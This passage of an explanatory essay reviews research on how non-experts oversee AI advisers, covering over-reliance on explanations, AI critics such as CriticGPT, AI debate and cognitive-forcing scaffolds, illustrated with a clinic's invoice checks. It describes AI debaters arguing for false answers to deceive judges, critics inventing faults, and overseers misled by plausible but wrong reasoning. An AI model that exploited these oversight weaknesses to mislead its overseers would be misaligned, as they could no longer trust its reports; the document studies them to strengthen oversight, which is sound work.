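Research on other tasks has mostly tested displays that steer people more strongly toward an answer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, many of them about deception, unsafe plans or bias. Some people saw up to three candidate answers from an AI, each with a short reason. Others saw the question split into smaller tasks, usually with the AI's answers already filled in. Overall accuracy changed little: it was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with the smaller tasks. But on questions the AI got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with candidate answers, and from 36.2% to 21.8% with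 the smaller tasks.

The comparison is observational, so differences other than the display may explain part of the drop. The scoring also used answers the AI gave separately, which didn't always match what people saw. Still, the pattern resembles the one Jain and colleagues found with reasoned verdicts.

People often failed to pick the right answer even when it was on the list they were shown. On one set of questions about deception, when the AI's top-ranked candidate was wrong but another was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. Xu and colleagues had noticed that people fixated on the first suggestion, but Shi and colleagues shuffled the candidates and hid the AI's ranking, so position can't explain this result. The wrong answer may have looked more convincing. Shi and colleagues think showing people evidence is a promising alternative, but they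 did not test it.

### Why explanations often fail

It seems natural to expect that people who can see an AI's reasons will notice when the reasons are bad. Yet many earlier experiments found that explanations left over-reliance unchanged or increased it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In simplified form, checking pays if

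*chance that the adviser is wrong × chance that checking reveals it × loss avoided > effort of checking*

An explanation doesn't change this calculation if checking it takes as much effort as the original task. Reading an AI's paragraph about a text, for instance, may be no easier than reading the text. An explanation can reduce over-reliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task. The formula may also explain why a reliable adviser is hard to supervise, since people will put less effort into looking for mistakes when mistakes are rarer.

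To test the idea, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to find which of a maze's four possible exits was real, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, which passed through a wall when the AI was wrong. On small and medium mazes, showing the route had no detectable effect on how often people accepted wrong suggestions. On large mazes, which were tedious to solve alone, it made people accept them less often.

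The same route written as a list of directions ("left, up, right") did not help. It contained the same information but took more effort to follow. Another version made mistakes obvious by colouring the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was very small, and a real adviser can't colour its own mistakes unless something else has already detected them. But the result suggests that people don't defer just out of habit when a mistake is obvious.

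Bonuses had different effects in the two studies. In the mazes, raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced over-reliance. Jain and colleagues offered their raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for at least 80% accuracy, but those who saw reasoning with a verdict still made mistakes by following it. The bonus did seem to make raters without help more accurate on the sentences that the adviser got wrong (67.1% instead of 61.4%). The effects may have differed because people who follow a highlighted route closely will notice if it crosses a wall, although they must then look for the real exit themselves. Studying a plausible argument more closely, by contrast, may only make it more persuasive. Neither study tested this explanation, and the bonus schemes also differed.

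### What makes an explanation checkable

Fok and Weld (2023) argued in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. For a single decision, it matters much less whether the explanation truthfully describes how the AI reached that answer. In one of their examples, an AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born. If it answers "Ulm" and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that gives Ulm as his birthplace, the reader can check the answer at a glance. If an AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, the reader learns why the AI thought so but still has to read the rest of the review to check, because the reviewer may have hated the film.

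The film review example shows a common problem, which Fok and Weld call "plausible but wrong". The AI gives a plausible reason for a false conclusion, so a person who checks the reason finds no flaw in it. People also reject correct answers because the AI gave bad reasons for them. Even someone who avoids that mistake still has to solve the problem alone, so the explanation saves no time.

The evidence needed to check an answer depends on the exact question. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the AI claims that one of them is the nearest. The shortest routes to all three exits would establish the claim, but a route to that exit alone would not. They haven't tested this, but a similar problem comes up at the clinic. If the adviser recommends a glove supplier as the cheapest, the office manager needs to see the other suppliers' prices as well as that supplier's.

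Fok and Weld support their theory with a table of 29 experimental comparisons. In five, they judged that the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five, the person and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, explanations showed no clear benefit of this kind. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were known. One of the five successes is the 2022 sandwiching experiment, in which people may have gained much of their score on the exam questions by deferring to the model. The maze experiments are better evidence because the researchers varied how much effort checking took and predicted most of the results in advance.

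Displays can also make checking easier without proving anything. Xu and colleagues found that suggestions helped most when they narrowed a long text to one hypothesis or offered a near miss that was easy to correct. On tedious tasks, people tended to use a suggestion as a shortcut and skip the checking. So pointing people to a place to look can help even if the adviser has misjudged what is there, provided they look.

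### When the adviser already knows the answer

Showing only evidence can waste what the adviser knows. If the adviser has worked out that an invoice is a duplicate but doesn't tell the office manager, she may pay it. In the second wave of the fact-checking study, people who saw only evidence were wrong on about a fifth of the sentences that the adviser had got right, compared with about a seventh for people who also saw its reasoning and verdict.

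Fok and Weld give the objection a more general form. Suppose a person has been right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, following the AI is sensible, even if it turns out to be wrong that time. Fok and Weld propose judging reliance by whether the person or the AI was expected to do better, since nobody knows the outcome when the decision is made. On this view, hiding the answer of a much more accurate AI only makes good decisions harder.

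Whether that argument holds depends on how often the adviser is right on the cases that actually reach the person. Let *a* be that share. The results for individual raters in the second wave allow a rough calculation, which Jain and colleagues do not make, of the expected percentage of correct decisions:

*person with evidence = 79.3a + 64.0(1 − a)*

*person with evidence, reasoning and verdict = 86a + 45(1 − a)*

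*adviser alone = 100a*

At *a* = 60.5%, as in the study, accuracy comes to 73.3% for a person shown evidence, 69.8% for a person shown the display with the verdict, and 60.5% for the adviser alone. The display with the verdict is better than evidence once the adviser is right more than about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, the adviser alone is more accurate than a person with either display, so the case shouldn't go to the person if accuracy is the only concern. So showing the verdict is the best of the three choices only when the adviser is right between about 74% and 76% of the time.

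The exact limits would differ with other people and other tasks, and the calculation assumes that the success rates stay the same as *a* changes. But the third wave had similar results. On sentences where the adviser was more confident, some fuller displays did better than evidence, but the adviser alone did better still. So if the adviser can reliably judge a whole class of payments, the clinic can let it settle them, since showing the office manager the verdict and asking for her signature mostly adds a delay.

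Withholding the verdict is sometimes a mistake. Evidence is useful only to someone who can interpret it, and a paragraph from an accounting standard, without the conclusion, won't help the office manager decide how to record a leased scanner. The law or the clinic's rules may also require her signature on payments that the adviser judges better than she does. In this situation, Fok and Weld note that explanations can bring a person's accuracy closer to the AI's because they tend to increase trust. The payments may then be more accurate, but her approval is no longer an independent check.

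If the clinic withholds the adviser's verdict from the office manager, it can still save the verdict, compare it with her own judgment once she has recorded it, and investigate if the two disagree.

### Two messages about the steriliser

Suppose the adviser has examined the second invoice from the repair firm. A weak message might be:

> Safe to approve. Confidence: 94%. The firm is on the approved supplier list, the amount matches its usual charge, and follow-up visits are common after this kind of repair.

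Every statement about the firm could be true even if the engineer never came back. The message gives the office manager three good reasons to pay but nothing that would help her spot a false bill. If she remembers only one visit, the 94% figure could make her doubt her memory.

A better message about the same invoice might be:

> The firm has sent two invoices for 310 euros each, one for "replacing door seal, visit of 3 March" and one for "replacing door seal, visit of 12 March". The clinic's order is for one visit. The scanned files include a signed worksheet for 3 March but none for 12 March. The search did not cover the visitors' log, which is on paper.

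The office manager can open both invoices and the order to confirm the quotations. She can then check the log for 12 March, which takes a minute and requires no accounting. If the engineer signed in that day, she has good reason to think the visit took place, and she can ask the firm for the missing worksheet. If he didn't, she can hold the payment and call the firm. The missing worksheet alone doesn't prove that the visit never happened, because someone may have forgotten to scan it.

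This message isn't neutral either, because the adviser has put two nearly identical lines next to each other, which will make most readers suspect a duplicate. The office manager also has to trust that the search of the scanned files was thorough. But if her suspicion is wrong, she can find that out from the log, whereas the weak message doesn't point her to anything that could correct the verdict.

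The better message takes longer to read and act on. If the clinic attached a message like that to every order of printer paper, she would probably soon stop opening the log.

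## Criticism and opposing arguments

The office manager can't read a full account of the evidence for every payment. An adviser can give her less to read by commenting only where it finds something wrong. Researchers call this kind of adviser a *critic*. For a disputed payment, the clinic could also have two advisers argue opposite sides to her, which is known as *debate*. Both methods give her arguments, which can mislead. In the fact-checking study, people who read reasons for a wrong verdict did worse than people who had no help. The hope is that an objection or an opposing argument will make her doubt a wrong answer she would otherwise accept.

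### How a critic works

A critic receives the task and the finished work and lists objections. For each one, the critic should quote the faulty passage and explain what is wrong with it, so that the overseer knows where to look. The overseer then upholds or dismisses each objection and decides what to do about the work as a whole.

Suppose an AI critic helps an office manager check another AI's bookkeeping. If the critic says an invoice charges for ten boxes of gloves but the delivery note records eight, she can compare the two documents and confirm this. If it wrongly says the invoice has no order number, she can find the number at the foot of the page and dismiss the objection. But if it objects to booking a leased scanner as an expense, she can't tell whether the fault is real, because a correct objection and an invented one would sound equally expert to her.

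A critic therefore depends on real faults being easier to show than invented ones. The condition can be written as a ratio:

*odds that an objection she upholds is real = odds that an objection is real before she checks it × (share of real faults she upholds ÷ share of invented faults she upholds)*

Suppose the critic objects to 114 of the clinic's 1,000 payments in a year, and 16 of these objections are real. If the supervisor upholds 14 of the 16 real objections and 10 of the 98 invented ones, she holds 24 payments, 14 of them correctly. If she can't tell real objections from invented ones and upholds half of each, she holds 57 payments, 8 of them correctly. That is about one in seven, the same as if she had picked objections at random. These figures also leave out the faults that the critic misses. If she treats a lack of objection as approval, those payments go out unchecked.

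### Critics for summaries and code

In an early test, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave model-written criticisms to paid workers looking for flaws in summaries, as reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. With this help, the workers found more faults, both minor and serious, and took only slightly longer. The increase was largest for minor faults. Most of the criticisms the workers wrote drew on one of the model's, and they edited only 15.3% of those. The model's criticisms may have been good enough to leave alone, or the workers may have accepted them without much thought.

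OpenAI followed with CriticGPT, a critic for computer code, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. To train it, they paid programmers to plant subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The same programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code. They knew where the bug was, so they could easily see which critiques had found it. The researchers trained a second model to predict the programmers' ratings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model rated highly.

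CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per piece of code. But it also invented bugs and complained about trivial matters far more often than they did. The two tendencies went together, since a critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues controlled the balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest score:

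*score = predicted human rating + length setting × number of passages criticised*

Raising the length setting makes the adviser find more real faults but also invent more. The researchers did not know which setting was best for their own purpose, improving the training of other models. For the clinic, missing a fraud does much more harm than holding a sound payment, so it could accept many false objections. The office manager has to check every objection, so her patience limits how many the clinic can accept.

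Reviewers also worked with CriticGPT, starting from a form that already contained its comments. These teams wrote critiques about as thorough as CriticGPT's alone, with fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, but they still invented more bugs than reviewers working alone. The reviewers mostly kept or deleted comments and seldom added their own, so they contributed mainly by filtering out the critic's mistakes. They could run the code and consult manuals to do this. An overseer without such skills can filter only the objections she can test in some other way.

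In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second reviewer gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The comparison favors CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. About three in four of its reports did not lead to a substantially lower rating.

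The code in these experiments was short, and McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread over many lines. A supplier who adds a few euros to each of forty invoices would pose a similar problem for the clinic's critic, because each invoice contains little to object to.

### How a debate works

Suppose the clinic sets up a debate about the second invoice for repairing the steriliser. The office manager first records her own view. One adviser has to argue that the engineer came twice and the clinic should pay, and the other has to argue that the invoice is a duplicate. Each writes an opening statement without seeing the other's. They then answer each other's claims for a fixed number of rounds, or until she has heard enough, and then she decides.

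The adviser for payment might claim that the firm always makes a follow-up visit. If that is false, its opponent can cite three earlier repairs that had only one visit each. An adviser arguing for the truth can usually find evidence like this, which the other adviser then has to keep explaining away. This depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, a condition that *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) takes from the 2018 proposal of AI debate by Irving, Christiano and Amodei.

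The condition can fail in several ways. The refutation may be too technical for the overseer to follow, as it probably would be in a debate about the leased scanner. The adviser arguing for the correct answer may overlook the decisive evidence, or be unable to access it because it is in a paper log. The overseer may also find the false story more likely.

### Debate against a single assigned adviser

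Michael and colleagues tested debate on questions about science fiction stories that the judges had not read. Debaters had the full story and could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine quotations. For comparison, judges from the same group also questioned a single adviser assigned to argue for one of two answers, and the assigned answer was wrong half the time. Most of the debaters and judges came from New York University's debate team. The researchers also ran both arrangements with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and advisers.

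*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions, with GPT-4-Turbo making the arguments. Its 21 human judges were trained and selected based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their decisions.

| Accuracy of human judges | No adviser | One adviser, assigned a side | Two advisers in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
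| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Debate did better in two of the three comparisons. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, so an opponent had little to expose. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). By contrast, human advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

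In 52% of the wrong decisions with a single human adviser, the judge failed to get key evidence from an adviser who was hiding it. An opponent in a debate can supply that evidence, but in 46% of the wrong decisions in debates, the debater on the right side had not made the best use of the story. In 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

Genuine quotations were essential because, as Khan and colleagues point out, a debater could otherwise invent a version of the story in which its answer is correct, and the judge could not tell. The judges also lacked access to the story, so debate helped partly by showing them passages they couldn't look up. An overseer with access to all the documents has less to gain from debate.

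The single adviser is also a harsh comparison, because no clinic would choose an adviser that is wrong half the time. The results from Michael and colleagues allow a rough estimate, which they do not make, of how a better one would do. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the adviser argues for the right answer:

*accuracy with a single adviser = a × accuracy when it is right + (1 − a) × accuracy when it is wrong*

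The experiments show that debate can protect people from an adviser that may be arguing for something false, but they don't show that debate works better than a single adviser that tries to be right and usually is. Judges were right 60% of the time when the human adviser argued for the wrong answer, which implies about 88% when the adviser argued for the right one. At these rates, judges with a single adviser would match the 84% accuracy of debate if the adviser were right about 86% of the time. Someone who always accepted that adviser's answer would do slightly better. In practice, judges would trust a better adviser more, which would help them when it is right and hurt them when it is wrong.

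### Both arguments from a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues tested that second situation in the first of their two experiments. They gave 192 people from an online platform four two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. The adviser was an OpenAI chat model from 2023, and the team chose the questions so that its direct answers were right for exactly three of each person's four questions.

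Participants made a first guess, then talked freely with the model and gave a final answer. Before the conversation, half of them also read two arguments by the model, one for each possible answer. First guesses were right 55% of the time. Final answers were right 73% of the time for participants who had read the arguments and 69% for the others. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so neither group did better than it would have by copying the model's answers. The difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance.

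People who had read both arguments did move less towards the model's answer than the other group, and they were more accurate on questions that the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison of accuracy, so it needs confirming in a new experiment, though chance alone would be very unlikely to produce such a difference (*p* < 0.001). They found no matching loss of accuracy on questions that the model got right. But people who had read both arguments reported probabilities that fitted the results less well, perhaps because deferring confidently works well when the model is right three times in four.

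A gain on wrong answers can disappear in the overall score for a simple reason:

*overall change = (1 − a) × gain where the adviser is wrong − a × loss where it is right*

If the entire four-point difference between the groups came from the quarter of questions that the model got wrong, people gained about 16 points on those questions. With an adviser that is right 95% of the time, the same gain would add only 0.8 points overall, and a one-point loss on the other questions would outweigh it. Such a loss is plausible, because Kenton and colleagues found one in 2024 when AI systems acted as judges. Opposing write-ups also brought no benefit in the Google DeepMind study.

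The clinic might still accept some needless holds on large payments to catch more of the adviser's rare mistakes, but on small payments the extra reading would probably cost more than the mistakes.

### The 2026 experiment on changing people's minds

The most recent experiment with human judges tests whether debate can correct a belief someone already holds. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological subjects. In one pair, one statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other is that it funded research into them and concluded they were not viable. Participants chose a statement, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Another group questioned a single copy that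 had been assigned one of the statements. Participants were not allowed to look anything up.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate (*p* = 0.028). Among the 80 people with a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started about ten points lower and so had more room to improve. Its final accuracy was also hard to distinguish from guessing between two statements, and the difference between the two groups' final scores, 53 of 92 against 39 of 80, could be due to chance.

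How people changed their minds is better evidence for debate. The published percentages correspond to these numbers:

| | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Single assigned adviser | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

If people had simply guessed the second time, they would have switched about as often from right answers as from wrong ones. That happened with a single adviser, but after a debate people gave up wrong answers about three times as often as right ones. The single adviser still raised people's average confidence from 57% to 73%, a larger increase than debate produced. Average pay also differed, at about £11 an hour with the single adviser and £17 with debate, which may have affected how carefully people read.

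Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carries over to related questions. A third group of 89 people answered one question, read a debate about it, and then answered a different question on the same subject. They were right 50.6% of the time before the debate and 58.4% after it. Because the questions differed, the second set may just have been easier. The test of whether 58.4% was better than guessing gave *p* = 1.0, and the plausible range for that score runs from 49% to 67%.

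That *p*-value includes a correction for the study's many tests, and it doesn't prove that there was no effect. Without the correction, it would be roughly 0.14, which is still weak evidence. Carro and colleagues argue that the benefit carried over because this group's final score was close to that of the first debate group. But the difference between the groups is uncertain by about 14 points in either direction, so the data are compatible with both full carry-over and none. The clinic couldn't safely assume that a debate about one repair bill makes the office manager better at judging the next.

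Combining several people's answers looked more promising. When the researchers formed groups of three afterwards and took each group's majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting people discuss the question with each other brought no measurable further improvement. An organisation with several overseers could therefore collect their votes separately, which takes less time than a meeting.

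### Why AI judges can't stand in for people

Researchers often use a weaker AI system as the judge because it can read thousands of debates cheaply. In the 2026 study, results for AI judges were more mixed than its title suggests. When the judges had no instructions about what to believe, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most other judges showed no clear change.

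These model judges differed from the human ones in ways that matter for the result. Several already knew most of the answers, so they could learn little from a debate. In other runs, the researchers instructed the models to hold a false belief but to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that keeps its answer may be following the first instruction, unlike a person who keeps a mistaken belief.

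In the story experiments, neither the people nor the AI judges had the text. Debate helped both, but the people were more accurate. They were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% with a single adviser, compared with 76% and 54% for the AI judges. AI judges also became less accurate as the single adviser became more persuasive. These figures don't show how far people share that weakness.

Experiments with AI judges still help researchers decide what to test on people. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with its solution, and a weaker model, the judge, decided whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better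 than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less of its own checking when it had the critic's opinion to summarise.

Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Stopping there would save an overseer time, but the human judges of 2023 made some of their mistakes because they stopped after one round. People may need a second round to notice what a model picks up from the first. Five combinations of models are too few to be sure of the pattern even for AI judges, and only an experiment with people can show whether it holds for them.

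### When to use a critic, two sides or neither

An AI critic suits work where faults can be pinpointed and the overseer can test each objection herself. At the clinic, such faults include wrong quantities, changed bank details and repeated invoice numbers. The critic must also find faults she would miss, and the clinic has to configure it so that she can check every objection it raises. A single critique with quotations is a sensible starting point, since there is little evidence yet that a longer exchange is worth her time.

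A debate between two AI advisers makes more sense when a payment has two plausible explanations and the evidence is spread across more documents than the supervisor can read, as could happen in a dispute with a cleaning firm over two years of extra hours. Both advisers need access to the same files, and software must check their quotations. Since two copies of one model may overlook the same thing, the supervisor should also be free to introduce evidence that neither has mentioned. Debate is easier to justify when she has reason to distrust a single adviser than when that adviser is nearly always right.

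A non-expert supervising an AI that handles a clinic's payments often needs neither an AI critic nor a debate between AI advisers. Two advisers could argue at length about whether the engineer came back on 12 March, but she could find out in a minute by checking the visitors' log. If the dispute is about how to book the leased scanner, neither a critic nor a debate gives her the knowledge to judge it, and she would do better to ask the accountant. Even an objection that is easy to test protects the clinic only if she tests it, and she can just as easily agree with the critic and move on to the next payment.

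## Getting the overseer to do the checking

The clinic can't force the office manager to think about an objection, but it can make it harder for her to approve a payment without looking at anything. A *scaffold* is a structure of steps, questions or prompts that helps a person check something without doing the checking for them. In a full scaffold for one payment, she records a first judgment, works through checks she can carry out, answers questions and looks at a named source. She then sees the adviser's view, if the clinic shows it, before she decides and gives a reason. Every step takes time, and if she finds the steps pointless she will look for ways around them.

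### Recording a first judgment

The office manager enters "pay" or "hold" and how sure she is before she sees anything from the adviser. This keeps the adviser's opinion from anchoring hers. It also records what she would have done alone, which anyone measuring over-reliance later will need. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 payments a year would take her about eight hours. She may resent having to give an opinion on the leased scanner, so the screen should also accept "can't tell".

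A first judgment is one form of *cognitive forcing*, a step that interrupts quick, habitual decisions and makes a person think. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic pauses for the same purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing steps in an experiment with 199 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour, each from about ten options.

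A simulated AI suggested replacements and estimated how much carbohydrate each would cut. On a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. With a forcing step, participants either had to decide before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

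| Share of correct answers | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing steps reduced the share of people who copied its choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%. The steps recovered a little under half of the accuracy people had lost by seeing wrong suggestions. People with no AI still did much better on those questions.

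Across all questions, forcing made no detectable difference. The averages in the table imply that when the AI was right, people named the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and about 67% of the time with a forcing step. That gap may be noise, but extra thought can also lead people to reject good advice. Buçinca and colleagues mention earlier research in which people resisted unrequested advice when it contradicted their first idea.

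The three forcing steps did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to think that a first judgment protects people better than a 30-second wait. The clinic might still prefer the first judgment because it leaves a record.

### Who benefited, and who complained

Participants rated the designs with forcing steps as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also rated them slightly lower on trust and on wanting to use the system often, but those differences could be due to chance. The participants who liked and trusted their design most did worst when the AI was wrong. A satisfaction survey could therefore lead the clinic to choose the less safe design.

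Buçinca and colleagues also measured participants' *need for cognition*, or how much they enjoy mental effort, and split them into a higher and a lower half. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% in the higher half and from 3% to 6% in the lower half, though the smaller gain could be chance. The researchers concluded that forcing mostly helps people who already like to think, but the evidence is mixed. The share of answers that named the right ingredient rose almost equally in both halves, from 8% to 29% in the higher half and from 9% to 26% in the lower.

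The higher half also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the simpler ones, while the lower half's ratings showed no clear change. So the extra steps may well help an office manager who complains about them. To limit the annoyance, Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective forcing steps only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. At the clinic, those might be large payments and first payments to new suppliers.

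### Checks a layperson can carry out

Once the office manager has recorded her judgment, she needs to know where to look. A list of specific things to check about the payment makes her less likely to overlook something or judge by general impression. Someone has to write that list, though, and if it is long and trivial, she will learn to tick items off without thinking.

A useful check must require only the documents and knowledge the overseer has, and its result must depend on whether the payment is sound. Suppose the clinic's laundry firm bills 486 euros for April, and the clinic may already have paid for the same work.

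| Check | Can she carry it out? | Would a duplicate change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Is 486 euros the firm's usual monthly charge? | Yes | No |
| Is the firm an approved supplier? | Yes | No |
| Has the clinic already paid for any of these collections? | Yes, from the collection slips and earlier invoices | Yes |
| Is the tax treatment right? | No | No |

As with a critic's objections, each result multiplies the odds that the payment is sound by the chance of that result if the payment is sound, divided by its chance if the payment is faulty. Suppose she starts at nine to one that the laundry bill is sound, and the only fault she has in mind is a duplicate. A duplicate would also match the usual charge, so the first check multiplies the odds by one. Suppose a search for overlapping payments would find an overlap in 95% of duplicates and, through some mix-up, in 2% of sound bills. If she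 finds an overlap, the odds fall to about 0.19 to one, or roughly a one-in-six chance that the bill is sound.

The office manager shouldn't assume that she can check the adviser's verdict by reading its chain of reasoning to see which facts the verdict depends on. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tested 80 people on 50 multiple-choice questions about which parts of an AI's reasoning text actually depended on which others. Nobody got more than half right. A scientific background, frequent use of AI and long deliberation made no difference.

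The list must also keep the question of whether the clinic should pay at all. The model in Xu and colleagues' experiment left out this kind of question when it divided up cases of deception.

### Asking instead of telling

The adviser can put a check to the office manager as a statement, such as "These collections appear on an earlier invoice", or as a question, "Do these collections appear on an earlier invoice?" A question is harder to skip because she has to answer it. But answering takes longer, and an adult who runs a clinic may feel that a machine is quizzing her.

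*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) compared the two forms in an experiment with 204 people, who judged whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid. One group received no feedback, one received an AI's explanation of what was right or wrong with the reasoning, and one received the same kind of information phrased as a question. The group that received questions was better at recognising flawed statements than either of the other groups.

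The AI in this experiment was always correct, which limits what the result means for oversight. A question based on a correct judgment can work as a hint, so people may have scored higher by taking the hint, by thinking for themselves, or both. If the AI were sometimes wrong, its questions could hint at the wrong answer. The task also suited laypeople because they had everything they needed to judge an argument's logic in front of them, which wouldn't be true with the leased scanner.

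Microsoft includes the technique in its design examples for AI products. Its *AI-framed questioning* warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and tells designers to test them in context with the system's actual users.

### Looking at a named source

If the adviser asks "Did the laundry firm collect every week in April?", the overseer may answer from memory. Naming the source to check, here the folder of signed collection slips, prevents that, and the check takes a minute or two. Open-ended research takes much longer. At 20 minutes per payment, 1,000 payments would take more than 330 hours a year.

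Researching a question online can also fail to correct a wrong belief, as Recchia and colleagues found in their second experiment. Over several weeks, they paid 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 two-choice questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban. Participants first recorded how likely they thought each answer was to be right. They then read an answer with reasons from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and updated their estimate. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, but participants knew only that it was usually, not always, right. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received a list of questions to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

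The guided group was right 73% of the time and the unguided group 74%. Neither group did better than they would have by copying the model's answers. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This happened even in the second of the two waves, when participants earned an extra $15 for each correct answer on most questions.

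Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. A wrong answer about a contract might contain five true statements and one bad step. Someone who looks up only the five true statements learns almost nothing about whether the conclusion is correct.

Ten other people answered the questions with web searches alone and were also right 73% of the time, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers, while two others scored only 58% and 50%. Scores in the main experiment clustered near the model's own accuracy, as they would if most people ended up adopting its answers. The web-only group was small and not randomly assigned, so its results can't establish that seeing the model's answers held back the best researchers, but the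 clinic should take that possibility seriously when it decides whether to show a verdict before or after the research.

### When a model guides the checking of its own answer

The model's research questions did not make people any better at rejecting its wrong answers. Participants with and without this guidance moved equally towards those answers, but the guided group moved less towards the model's correct ones. In the first wave, guided participants did slightly worse than the others (72% against 74%, *p* = 0.027). That gap disappeared in the smaller second wave, which had the bonus and more freedom to go over 20 minutes.

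Experts judged only about 40% of the model's questions likely to send a non-expert in a useful direction. But wherever the model was wrong, the experts found at least one such question on the list. The non-experts either didn't pursue these questions or didn't recognise what they had found.

One example concerned the best Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The model had chosen between two sentences on the grounds that a word in one means "cry" and a word in the other means "scream". It told participants to look up those two words first, and gave low priority to checking whether an idiom might affect the translation. Anyone who followed that order would begin by repeating a step the model had already taken.

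A model that overlooks something when it answers is likely to overlook it again when it chooses what to check, even if it isn't trying to mislead. The experiment doesn't prove that this was the cause, because no group received questions from a different model or an expert. The lists may also have distracted people from better ideas of their own, or the topics may have been too hard to research in 20 minutes. A newer model would probably write better questions, though its wrong answers might also be more convincing. Still, the result shows that a system's guidance on its own work can't be assumed to be a safeguard without testing.

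The clinic's bookkeeping agent therefore shouldn't choose the questions about its own payments. An adviser built on a different model is a better choice, though it may share the agent's mistakes. The accountant could instead write a short list of questions for all payments of a given kind before anyone has seen a particular bill, so that the questions can't hint at a verdict on it. The list covers only faults that the accountant thought of, so it should end with an open question, such as "Do you know anything about this payment that the documents don't show?"

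### The adviser's view, the decision and the reason

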